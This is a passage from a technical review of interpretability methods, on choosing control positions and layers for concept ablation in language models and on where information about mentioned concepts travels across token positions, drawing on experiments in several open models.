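The sensible control for a mention that spans several tokens is a block of the same length elsewhere in the prompt. If the tokenizer splits "Stradivarius" into four pieces, the mention is four neighbouring tokens, while a random set of four is usually scattered over the prompt. Ablating neighbouring tokens could do more damage than ablating scattered ones if neighbours hold copies of the same information, because no copy survives. It could do less if each token holds something different.

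Controls can also match the spacing between separate mentions. The violin's mentions are 16 tokens apart. Nine other pairs of positions, such as "arrived" and "plays", have the same spacing and avoid the piano and the final position. Nine pairs are too few for a convincing result from one prompt, so matching the spacing makes it more important to use many prompts.

### Layer

Every set of positions should be ablated at the same layers, because depth alone can create an apparent advantage. *Geometric Evolution Maps* first compared removing a concept direction at the layer where the concept was easiest to separate with removing it at a later "handoff" layer, just after the direction had stopped rotating from layer to layer. Removal at the handoff layer reduced the final separation more in 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model. The handoff layer's greater depth could explain this result,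 though it looked like an advantage of waiting until the direction had settled.

The paper then compared each handoff layer with a control layer at a similar depth. Ablating the handoff layer had the larger effect in only 263 of 493 cases (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The original advantage came from ablating later. The outcome measure was the separation of internal states at the final layer, so a late ablation left the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

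The effect of depth also depends on where the researcher measures it. In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found that ablations in the last quarter of the layers changed the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablations in the first quarter. But across four combinations of model and dictionary, the early ablations disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much as late ones did. Yan and colleagues also found that total Jacobian energy falls with depth.

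These results are compatible. Cho and colleagues measured the logit at the token where they removed the latent, so even a late change can reach that output directly. In the violin prompt, a change at position 18 can reach position 28 only through attention, and few layers remain for that after a late ablation.

The best layer can differ between positions, so using the same layer for all of them is not quite enough. The researcher should measure the loss at every layer, or at several ranges of layers, and compare the whole curves for the mentions and the controls.

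Matching on layer doesn't always change the conclusion. Four of Huang's five important attention heads were in the first two layers, so random heads from the whole model were not an ideal control. Huang drew another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the original five, excluding those five. The average control effect rose from 0.029 to 0.051 nats, still far below the 0.412 nats for the chosen heads, and none of the 1,000 sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

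Huang could calculate the figure for each set of heads from the effects of single heads. This doesn't work for positions, because the model may use one mention when another is ablated, so each control set needs its own joint ablation.

### Replacement value

A researcher who replaces whole states has to choose what to put in their place. The usual options are zero, an average state, a state from a random other input, or the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson's comparison, cited earlier for how much damage each option does, also shows that the choice changes how a model's parts rank in importance.

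The reference ranking of the model's parts came from counterfactual replacement, which takes the state from a closely matched prompt with different names. The ranking from zeroing correlated with it at only 0.59, compared with about 0.83 for average or resampled values and 0.91 for the least damaging constant. The tests covered attention heads and MLPs on a single task. But testing site specificity also involves ranking, in this case of positions, so zeroing seems a poor default for comparing them.

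Replacing states with an average can also bias the comparison between sets of positions. Function words and punctuation are so common that the average over all tokens may be closer to the usual state at "the" than at "violin". Inserting it would then be more disruptive at the mentions than at function words. An average over nouns, or a state resampled from another noun, makes the comparison fairer, and each control position should get a replacement suited to its own class. Researchers can also avoid the problem by fitting the least damaging constant separately for each set of positions, but this requires many similar prompts.

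Directional ablation involves the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose the researcher replaces the violin component with its average over ordinary text, 0.4, instead of with zero. This makes the doses less equal, even though it is supposed to be the gentler replacement. They become 5.6 at the mentions and 0.1 at the random tokens, so their ratio rises from 12 to 56.

Counterfactual replacement usually makes the most natural change, but Li and Janson point out that the matched prompt can reveal information about the original. In the violin prompt, a state taken from a version where Ben chose the piano still indicates that he chose an instrument. If the result changes with the replacement value, the researcher should report the difference rather than pick one value.

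### What remains after matching

Matching only helps with differences that the researcher can identify. Noël's main experiment suggests that much of the variation between positions is hard to predict. It starts from the common practice of testing sparse autoencoders by removing a latent at the token where it is most active. That token depends on how the autoencoder was trained, so latents from two autoencoders may be tested at different positions.

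To study this, Noël trained six autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They all started from the same initial weights, so that a given latent would mean roughly the same thing in each, and they all saw the same 12 million tokens. Each used a different training choice:

- an unrestricted decoder
- a decoder that could move only slightly from its starting values
- a decoder with a tighter limit on that movement
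- a learning rate ten times lower
- half as many active latents per token
- the training text in a different order

Noël repeated the design on Gemma-3-1B, removing each latent at up to six tokens and measuring the KL divergence in the prediction at the same token.

For a given latent, two of the small autoencoders trained for the experiment had the same top token (the one where the latent was most active) only 13.9% of the time in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Choosing randomly among the tokens where the latent was active would have produced 3.5% agreement in Gemma-2-2B. With four times as many sequences, agreement fell to 10.0% and 9.4% because there were more candidate tokens. Six autoencoders that Google released for Gemma-2-2B also often disagreed, with matched latents sharing a top token between 30% and 48% of the time, depending on the pair.

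Noël then calculated how much of the variation in measured effects came from a latent seeming to behave differently in different autoencoders. When each autoencoder was measured at positions chosen from its own most active tokens, this share was 7.6% in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B. When all six autoencoders were measured at the same tokens, it fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. The 0.0% means the share was too small to detect, because negative estimates are set to zero. A second rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 0.0% for Gemma-2-2B but 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B, so the size of the fall in Gemma-3-1B depends partly on the rule. Both comparisons use only latents active at common tokens in all six autoencoders, 93 in Gemma-2-2B and 53 in Gemma-3-1B.

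This varies the position at which a latent's effect is measured. It does not compare a concept's mentions with random sites, since the latent was active at every position tested, and it does not follow the effect to a later answer. It does matter for control positions chosen because the violin direction is strong there. If a researcher tests two estimates of that direction and chooses control positions separately for each, both the direction and the positions change, so the two estimates should be tested with the same control positions.

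The largest share of the variation, 67.4%, came from differences between positions for the same latent. Noël found that a token's place in the text and how active the latent was there together explained only 0.5% of these differences. Matching on distance and dose might therefore leave most of the variation between positions uncontrolled. The remedy is to average over many positions and prompts, so that unexplained differences may cancel out.

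Wilam's ablations show that even a large number of random sets must be used with care. For each of 16 Python constructs, Wilam zeroed the 5% of neurons most associated with it and compared the damage with that from zeroing random sets of equal size. In the fully trained model, zeroing the chosen neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing the average random set, and it did more damage than that average for 14 of the 16 constructs.

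But a few random sets happened to include neurons that the model relied on heavily, and these sets did far more damage than the rest. As Wilam drew more sets, more of these extreme cases appeared and the spread kept growing, so an effect expressed in standard deviations of the random sets would have depended on how many were drawn. Wilam instead compared the chosen neurons with the random average and counted the constructs for which they did more damage. Attention sinks could cause the same problem for random positions, but the randomisation test described earlier avoids it because it uses only ranks.

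### Confounds and controls

In this table, "overstates" means that the confound makes the mentions look more important, relative to the controls, than they are.

| Confound | Likely bias | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Overstates, because the concept is usually stronger at its mentions | Use equal-sized perturbations or controls where the direction is equally strong |
| Matching too closely | Understates, if a strong component is what makes the mentions matter | Report the result with and without dose matching |
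| Distance from the answer | Understates if controls are closer to the end; overstates if many come before the first mention | Match distances, or exchange the concepts' places across prompts |
| Token class and frequency | Either direction | Use the other concept's mentions, or tokens of the same class and similar frequency |
| First token and attention sinks | Understates, because a few huge losses raise the control average | Exclude them by a rule set in advance and report the median |
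| Adjacency | Either direction | Use blocks of equal length, or pairs with the same spacing |
| Layer | Overstates if the layer is the best one for the mentions; understates if it is too late for them | Ablate all sets at the same layers and compare results across depth |
| Replacement value | Overstates if an average over all tokens suits the controls better | Use averages or resampled states from the same token class, and try several values |
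| Positions chosen by the direction under test | Either direction, when comparing estimates of a direction | Use the same positions for every estimate |
| A few very damaging control sets | Understates, if the effect is expressed in standard deviations | Use ranks within each prompt and many prompts |

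## Where does information about a mentioned concept go?

Several of these controls depend on where the model has put copies of the concept. In the tasks researchers have traced most closely, the information follows a fairly regular path. Early layers combine the pieces of a name at its last token, where early and middle layers also add facts about the thing named. Attention then copies the information needed for the answer to later positions, especially the last one. Most of the evidence comes from short factual or arithmetic prompts, so the path may be different in long texts.

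### Combining the pieces of a name

In the name "Michael Jordan", a model can first identify the basketball player at the position of "Jordan". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) sketches how this could work, using an idealised diagram rather than an experimental result. In the diagram, one attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", an MLP there combines the two names and adds "basketball", and another head carries that to the end of the prompt.

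In autoregressive models, the last token of a subject's name is special only because tokens can't attend to later ones. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens and lets every token attend in both directions. Edits to a fact still succeeded at least 97.5% of the time when made at the first token of the subject's name or at an average over the whole name. In that model, every token of the name carries usable information about the whole name.

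*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on names in ordinary decoder-only models. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model repeat something from earlier in the text. Suppose the text contains "windowpane", which the tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", and the model is about to write the word again. In Llama-2-7b, token induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while concept induction heads attend to "ane", the word's last token, where the hidden state can represent the whole word.

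Feucht and colleagues looked for token induction heads and concept induction heads using sequences of random tokens that occurred twice. They patched the output of one head at a time into a run where the first copy of the sequence was different. A token induction head raised the probability of the next token. A concept induction head, patched just before a name, raised the probability of the name's second token one step later, which suggests it had copied more than one token.

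Replacing the outputs of the highest-ranked concept induction heads with average values made Llama-2-7b worse at translating words and at supplying synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When the token induction heads were replaced instead, the model failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear. Because the ablation removed heads at every position, the evidence about which token matters comes from where the heads attend. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between a head's concept-copying score and its attention to the last token of a name was only 0.44.

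Still, this supports the earlier rule that every piece of a split name counts as a mention. If the answer depends on what "Stradivarius" means, as the answer "bow" does, ablation at the last piece should do the most damage. If the model must repeat the name, it may need only the separate pieces, starting with the first. A researcher can also report the loss from ablating the last piece alone.

### Adding facts at the last token

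*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts. The method runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. The third uses the same noise but restores the state at one position and layer to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, restoring that one state was enough to bring back the answer.

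Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, whose outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. Causal tracing tests sufficiency, so it doesn't show that an undisturbed model needs this state.

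Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, converted hidden states into rankings of vocabulary tokens and measured what share of the top 50 occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the later layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J, the share approached 50% at the subject's last token, well above the other positions they checked. For the average of the name's initial embeddings, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, the top tokens in GPT-J included "piano", "composition" and "violin", none of which was in the name.

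The early MLPs seem to add most of this information. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the MLP updates at the subject's last token for ten consecutive early layers in GPT-2, the share of subject-related tokens fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention updates instead reduced it by less than 30%. Converting states to tokens is only an approximation, particularly in early layers, but this can't easily explain the drop after removing the MLP updates.

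*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on a wider range of models. GPT and LLaMA models fitted the older account of the MLPs' role, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs at the subject's last token.

But their methods did not all give the same result. When Choe and colleagues restored the subject's state but held the attention output at its corrupted value, the Qwen models lost little of the recovery. They concluded this technique doesn't suppress attention properly, and based their claim partly on a third method, which zeroes the output of attention or of the MLPs over five layers. So it is fairly uncertain which component adds the facts in Qwen. All three methods focused on the subject's last token, so they don't test whether another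 position would have worked as well.

### Copying to the last position

To find out when the information moves, Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject's tokens over a few layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which contains the question about the subject, reduced it by 35–45%, but in earlier layers. The question therefore seems to reach the last position before the fact about the subject does.

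In GPT-2, attention added an update whose top token was the final answer for 68.2% of the queries. That share fell to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject. The account therefore describes many factual predictions well, but not all. Geva and colleagues warn that information could have leaked to other positions before the blocked layers.

Patching states at different positions and layers shows more directly where the information is. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains how to interpret the results when two prompts differ in one token. If patching the state at that token changes the answer to the other prompt's answer, either the information has not left the token yet or the last position reads it directly from there in a later layer. If patching the state at the last position changes the answer, everything that matters about the token has already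 arrived there.

*Relation Before Entity* (2026) patched single tokens between factual prompts that ask the same question about different entities. In early and middle layers, patching the entity's token transferred the other entity's answer 90–100% of the time, while patching the final token did so about 2.4% of the time. In late layers, patching the entity's token transferred the answer 2–4% of the time, and patching the final token did so 88–97% of the time.

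### Adding days to a weekday

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed map of this kind in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" Each question has three variables: the day it names, the number of days to add (the offset), and the answer. They patched whole states between 4,096 pairs of questions, one position and layer at a time, and checked which variable had changed in the model's output.

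The offset reaches the last position at layer 15, but the day has not arrived there by then. Copying the last position's state at that layer from "two days after Monday" to "five days after Thursday" made the model answer "Saturday", which is Thursday plus two. This kind of replacement worked 81% of the time.

Patching the whole state could isolate the day only at the day's own token, and this stopped working after layers 15–17. Feucht and colleagues infer that an attention head in layer 18 copies the day to the last position. From about layer 18, patching the last position transferred the complete answer. The results followed the same order for questions about months and hours.

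The state at the last position already contains the offset when the day's information arrives, so copying the whole state would replace both. The researchers separated them with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a small set of directions to carry one variable. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping eight directions at the last position replaced the day correctly in 98.7% of test pairs, and swapping another eight replaced the offset correctly in 98.5%. Just after that MLP, swapping eight directions for the answer succeeded in 98.3% of pairs, and the original day was no longer cleanly separable. In the months version of the task, the success rate for the input month dropped by about 80 percentage points across the same MLP. Attention brings the day to the last position, and the MLP in the same layer combines it with the offset.

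A probe could still recover the circular arrangement of the weekdays at the day's own token across the layers, including those where patching that token no longer had any effect. A strong weekday component at "Monday" in layer 25 is therefore poor evidence that the model's output still depends on that component.

### Addition with ordinary numbers

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) found an even sharper change in Llama-3-8B. The model had to add two numbers with a three-digit sum, which its tokenizer represents as one token. Yan copied states from one addition problem to another, either at the last position alone or at all the other positions together, and counted how often the model gave the first problem's answer.

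| Experiment | State replaced | Success before the switch | Success after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Relation Before Entity* | Entity's token | 90–100% | 2–4% |
| *Relation Before Entity* | Final token | About 2.4% | 88–97% |
| Yan | All tokens except the last | About 99% | About 0% |
| Yan | Last token | 0% | 100% |

The switch in Yan's experiment came between layers 16 and 17. A second test zeroed the output of every attention block from a chosen layer onwards. Starting at layer 17 reduced accuracy to almost zero, but starting at layer 18 left it at 99.9% or higher. The text gives the boundary as layer 16 in some places and 17 in others, but the results are consistent if attention in layer 17 makes the last necessary transfer. After that, the model finishes the sum without further information from other positions.

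The two papers agree well on the general pattern. Feucht and colleagues number layers from 0 and Yan numbers them from 1, so a difference of a layer or two between their results means little. They differ more in how precisely they locate the information before the switch. The weekday experiment replaced the day at its own token, while Yan replaced every position except the last, so the sum could have depended on the digits, the plus sign or the equals sign. Each paper covers one model, and Yan notes that the boundary may change for longer answers because each new token can draw on the prompt again.

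### When there is more than one route

Information about a concept does not always follow a single path from mention to answer. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later findings that several mechanisms contribute to factual recall and that their effects add up. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found a clear exception to the single path in four open-weight models. In its prompts, a date determined which of several facts was correct, much as the year determines who was a country's president.

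The date influenced the answer by two routes. It changed the state at the subject's last token to fit the year in question, and information about the date also went directly to the last position. Most queries used both routes, and their effects added up. Removing the date's influence at the subject's last token would therefore leave the direct route intact.

Attention may also copy only a pointer to the concept. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes one way models retrieve paired items from a prompt. Applied to "The violin went to Ben", it would work roughly as follows. A pointer to the violin starts at "violin", and attention copies it to "Ben". When a later question names Ben, the pointer passes through "Ben" in the question to the last position, where the model uses it to retrieve "violin" from the original sentence. Some information about the violin would then leave its mention early,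 but the model would still need the concept at the mention until that retrieval.

Finding a mention may be a separate process from reading it. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that attention in the second half of the layers is enough to extract an entity from its token. But the deepest layers did this more reliably if earlier layers had attended to the same position, even though it held a competing entity at the time. The early attention must have supplied something other than the entity's identity, perhaps where to look. Replacing the whole state at a mention in an early layer might disrupt this information as well as delete the concept, which is another reason to prefer directional ablation.

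### Concepts with no mention

A model can also use a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching part of the last position's state from month questions into addition prompts. In over 60% of cases, the model then produced the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never produced a month. Conversely, patching from "6+8=" into a month question led the model to answer "February". The answer depends on the number 14, but no token in the question mentions it, so there is no mention at which to ablate it.

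The Gemma 3 27B experiment described earlier, which compared two ways of building concept vectors, shows something similar in running text. The experimenter prompted the model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept, such as blood. A second version of the prompt instructed the model not to think about the concept, and a third didn't mention the concept. The first prompt names the concept earlier in the context, but the sentence itself doesn't mention it. The experimenter discarded the cases where the model changed the sentence, usually by working the concept into it. With the first prompt, the model changed the sentence in 712 of 2,500 attempts.

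In the remaining sentences, the concept's component was stronger under that instruction than in the version that never mentioned the concept. The difference appeared in the second half of the model's 62 layers and was small compared with the variation among unrelated concepts. A second measure separated the conditions much more clearly. A decoder described individual states in words, and another language model scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept. The average score was 54.4 when the model was told to think about the concept, 1.2 when it was told not to, and 0.04 when the prompt never mentioned it.

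The concept's representation was strongest at tokens such as "the", "of" and "in", where the concept could plausibly have been the next word. In "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", it was stronger at the first "the" than at "sunset". The experiment measured these representations but didn't remove them, so it doesn't show that the model needed them.

Function words are not always neutral controls. In the violin prompt, position 17 is the "the" just before the second "violin". Since Ana has already taken the piano, the model probably predicts "violin" next, and the violin direction could be strong there. Measuring the component along this direction at each control position before the ablation would reveal such cases.

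### What this predicts for ablation

The order of events leads to a testable prediction about the violin. Suppose that attention starts copying the violin information away from its mentions in layer a, and has copied everything the answer needs by the end of layer b. The researcher removes the violin direction from the output of a single layer ℓ. There are three cases:

- If ℓ is below a, all the copying is still to come, and ablation at the mentions should do the most damage.
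- If ℓ is between a and b, some of the information has already left, and the damage should be smaller.
- If ℓ is b or higher, the damage should be close to zero, however strong the violin component still is at the mentions.

Here is how this might look in a 32-layer model where the copying takes place in layers 12 to 17. The losses are invented.

| Layer ablated | Loss at violin's mentions (nats) | Mean loss at random pairs (nats) | Loss at final position (nats) |
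|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 18 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At layer 5, ablating the concept at its own mentions does 2.4 nats more damage than ablating it at random pairs of positions, which is a strong site-specific effect. At layer 18 the difference is zero because neither ablation does any real damage. A researcher who tested only layer 18 might mistake this for a site-general effect. The concept still matters there at the final position, which the random pairs leave out. That position is a poor control, but it is worth ablating separately to see whether the information has reached it.

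By layer 25, removing the violin direction does little damage at any position. The model has already computed "bow", just as Llama-3.1-8B no longer keeps the original weekday separate once it has calculated the answer. The small effect at layer 25 therefore doesn't show that information about the violin was unnecessary in earlier layers.

The same reasoning applies when the researcher ablates a range of layers. The effect of ablating at the mentions depends on whether the range includes layers before the copying is complete. Removing the direction from layer 18 to layer 32 could miss all the copying, even though it covers 15 layers, while removing it at layer 5 alone could ruin the answer.

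Directional ablation might stop working at an earlier layer than whole-state patching. Once MLPs have added "strings" and "bow" to the state at "violin", attention can copy those facts without the violin direction, so the loss from ablation could fall before layer a even though the answer still depends on position 18. Running both interventions at every layer would reveal this, because there would be layers where patching the whole state still changed the answer but directional ablation did not.

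No single layer will suit every experiment. In Armstrong's tests, the copying began relatively later in the Qwen models than in the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The timing can also differ between two words in one question. In the weekday task, the offset reaches the last position at layer 15, and the day probably not until layer 18. Ablating "Monday" at layer 16 could therefore do great damage while ablating "two" does very little, even though the model cannot answer without both.

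## What have experiments that vary the position found?

As of October 2026, no published study seems to remove a concept at its own mentions, at another concept's mentions and at an equal number of random positions. One may exist under a different name, but the gap is plausible because most ablation studies vary the direction and keep the positions fixed. *The Concept Allocation Zone* calls its lack of tests at other positions "a known gap". Noël compared positions, but only ones where the latent under test was active.

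Several experiments do cover part of the comparison, and one comes quite close.

### One position from each condition

*Copying Before Suppression* tests Pythia-160M on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs once, and the readout is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The paper compares the model's last checkpoint with an early one (step 2,000), which gave the right name the higher logit only 31.7% of the time.

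The experiment replaced the whole state in layers 3 to 5 with random noise, scaled to the length of the original vector, at one position at a time. The four positions were the mention of Mary, the two mentions of John, and the token right after John's first mention ("went" in this example), which the paper calls a structural control.

| | Early checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference in the intact model | −0.753 | +3.790 |
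| Change from noise at "Mary" | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Change from noise at the first "John" | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Change from noise at the second "John" | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| Change from noise at "went" | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The paper uses these figures to show that only the second "John" changes sign during training. They also provide a small test of site specificity for "Mary", since they include the token that mentions her, the tokens that mention another name, and a token that names nobody.

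At the end of training, noise at "Mary" lowers the logit difference by 9.1, which is 4.6 more than noise at "went" and 4.9 more than noise at the second "John". The effect is largest at the answer's own mention. This isn't very surprising, since "Mary" occurs only once and the model has to get the name from there. The noise also destroys everything at that position, so the result doesn't show that a particular concept direction is needed.

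The loss at "went" is large enough to make the model favour John on average, and it is slightly larger than the loss at the second "John". A researcher who compared only those two positions would conclude that tokens that mention a name matter no more than other tokens.

Noise might do this much damage at any token in these layers, or "went" may be a poor control. Models often repeat earlier text by copying each token's identity to the token after it, where induction heads can use it, so "went" could well hold information about John. Distinguishing these explanations requires more than one control token, and a dozen random ones might be enough.

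John's two mentions also show a risk in ablating all of a concept's mentions together. Noise at the first mention raises the logit difference, while noise at the second lowers it. The first effect probably occurs because the model loses some of its support for "John", so the wrong answer's logit falls. If a researcher replaced both mentions at once, the two effects could partly cancel, which would hide how much each position matters. So it is worth reporting each mention's effect separately, as well as the effect of the full set.

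The experiment matched the positions fairly well in other respects. Each condition used one position and the same layers. "Mary" and the first "John" appeared in both orders across the prompts, which balanced their distance from the answer. Another test replaced the state at the second "John" with the state from a prompt that had a different name there. This changed the logit difference by +0.953 at the early checkpoint and −4.123 at the end of training, almost exactly as noise did, so the content of the replacement made little difference at that position.

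The change of sign shows that the role of a mention can depend on when in training it is tested. Early in training, the state at the second "John" pushes the model towards the wrong name, but by the end that state is needed for the right answer. The paper traces part of this change to an attention head that lowers the logit of the repeated name in the fully trained model. At the early point, in a separately trained model of the same size, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention.

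Over the same period, the difference between the losses from noise at "Mary" and at "went" grew from 2.7 to 4.6, but the ratio of the two losses fell from 4.3 to 2.0 because noise at "went" also became far more damaging. "Mary" therefore became more special by one measure and less special by the other, so a claim that site specificity grows or shrinks during training should give both figures.

### A noun and the end of its sentence

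The next closest test has no second concept and only one control position, but it removes selected directions instead of the whole state. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied how models track who did what to whom. Their prompts contained a sentence about two people, such as a doctor and a nurse, followed by a question like "Who treated someone?"

One experiment tested whether the model relies on what the researchers call its workspace, a part of the residual stream made up of directions that each, on average, raise the logit of one word. At a layer about three quarters of the way through the model, the researchers removed the ten most active of these directions, either at the noun for one of the people or at the last token of the sentence. They then measured how often the model still gave the right person.

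| Model | Intact | Ablated at the noun | Ablated at the end of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0% | 74.0% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3% | 73.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% | 76.8% | 79.2% |

In all three models the ablation did more harm at the noun, although the drop in Qwen was only about two points.

Dawlah and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion because they wanted to isolate damage to the assignment of roles. They gave each model a second task, identifying which of the two people matched a professional cue. For each task they calculated the share of the model's log-odds margin that the ablation removed, then subtracted the second task's share from the first's. In Gemma-3-27B-IT the difference was 0.275 at the noun and −0.001 at the end of the sentence. Removing ten random directions at the noun changed the state by about the same amount, but the difference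 was only 0.006. Three versions of the workspace directions gave similar results, from 0.284 to 0.334.

Gemma-3-12B had a similar figure at the noun, 0.273, but the random directions gave 0.101 and the ablation also harmed the second task, so the researchers don't count this as damage specific to roles. That matters less for the question of position, because the ablation removed information the model needed when applied at the noun, whether or not it was about roles, but not when applied at the end of the sentence.

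In Gemma-3-27B-IT, copying also finished later than in the arithmetic tasks described earlier, where the last position had received everything it needed by about the middle layers. The ablation affected the noun at only one layer, and the damage could reach the answer only through attention in roughly the last quarter of the model, so some of the necessary information was still at the noun at that point.

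The end of the sentence is a questionable control, though. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, a linear probe on the full state at that token identified the person's role with 97.8% accuracy. A probe on only the workspace part of that state reached 57.4%, slightly less than one on a random subspace of the same size. The position therefore held plenty of role information, and the ablation left nearly all of it in place. Replacing the whole state there might have done considerable damage.

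The experiment may not have removed the same thing at both positions, because the procedure picks the most active directions in a given state, and these are likely to differ between a noun and a full stop. The control subspace was random, but the two positions were fixed. The 600 families of sentences also use only three pairs of nouns. The confidence interval for the main result, 0.262 to 0.288, treats each family as a separate unit, so it probably overstates how precisely the result would carry over to new nouns.

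### A control that could only give zero

Matching the control positions on length doesn't help if the intervention cannot change anything there. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) compared the keyword in an instruction with other tokens in the prompt. One of their prompts lists two fields, "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and then asks for the value of "glyph". A second prompt is identical except that it asks for "fruit". To test whether the states at the keyword are sufficient to switch the model's answer, they copied those states from one prompt to the other, one layer at a time, and counted how often the model gave the other prompt's answer.

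In three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, copying the keyword's states often changed the answer in early layers but almost never did in later ones. For the control, Pola and Balasubramanian copied the states of an equally long stretch of tokens from the list of fields, which never changed the answer at any layer.

In their example prompts, the list comes before the keyword, so its states are the same in both prompts, whichever field the instruction asks for. Copying them replaces each state with itself, so no other result was possible. The control confirms that the code works but provides no evidence that the keyword is special.

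The high success rate at the keyword in the earliest layers is nearly as uninformative. The keyword is the only difference between the prompts, so replacing it before the first layer amounts to giving the model the other prompt. The depth at which the keyword stops mattering is the useful finding, and it was similar when the task had two steps instead of one.

A better comparison comes from the same experiment, in which the researchers also copied the state at the final token of the prompt. This token comes after the keyword, so its state can differ between the two versions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, copying it had almost no effect until the layers where the keyword's state stopped mattering. From then on it changed some answers, but never as often as copying the keyword's state had at its peak. Of the two positions, only the keyword's was sufficient to change answers in the early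 layers.

The tokens between the two, such as "Final answer only: one word", would also have made a good control, because their states can differ between the prompts and they don't name either field. In a sufficiency test, random positions should come after the first difference between the prompts. A necessity test is less vulnerable to this problem, because removing a direction changes the state wherever the direction is present.

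### Sentiment at commas

Older evidence on sentiment suggests that tokens that don't mention a concept can matter almost as much as the words that express it. Tigges and colleagues had Pythia-2.8b classify short film reviews as positive or negative. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered the logit difference by 71%, and removing it only at the commas lowered it by 18%.

They describe the commas as accounting for nearly half of the direction's effect, but the share depends on the measure. Full ablation lowered accuracy by 38 points, and ablation only at commas lowered it by 18, which is 47% of the full drop. Measured by logit difference, the commas account for only 25%, which is still substantial for a punctuation mark with no sentiment of its own.

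Replacing the whole state at each comma with the average comma state had about the same effect, lowering the logit difference by 17% and accuracy by 19 points. This suggests that most of the information the model used from the commas for the classification lay along the sentiment direction.

The experiment has no condition that removes the direction only at words like "great" or "dull", so it can't show whether those words matter more than commas. It also has no condition that removes the direction at an equal number of other neutral tokens, such as "the" or "film". If that removal had also caused an 18-point drop, sentiment would be spread over the whole review instead of collected at commas.

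A second experiment did compare the role of words with that of commas. In each story, one person loves parties and another hates them, and the model had to predict how one of the two would feel about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues replaced the values that attention heads could copy from each preference phrase with values from a story with the opposite preference.

| Values replaced | Change in logit difference |
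|---|---|
| Phrase and comma | −75% |
| Phrase only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The two commas contributed about as much as the phrases before them, although the phrases contain several times as many tokens. The two effects were also almost exactly additive, so neither the commas nor the phrases seem to have compensated for the other. However, the researchers held the model's attention weights fixed to measure how much it was using the commas. This prevented the model from shifting attention to other tokens when a comma became unhelpful. A normal ablation lets the model adapt and might do less damage.

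The effect of changing punctuation, relative to changing words, also grew with distance. In another version of the stories, each preference ended with a full stop, and the researchers inserted irrelevant text after it. With no extra text, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases. This ratio rose to 0.63 with ten extra tokens, 0.92 with 18, and 1.15 with 22.

The same concept could appear site-specific in a short prompt but not in a longer one, even if the words that express it are the same. The violin prompt has a full stop at position 19, straight after the second mention. That token could hold a summary of who chose what, so it would be unsafe to treat it as a neutral control. A researcher should also keep the distance between the mentions and the question roughly constant, or vary it deliberately.

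### Evidence in the recording, answers in the question

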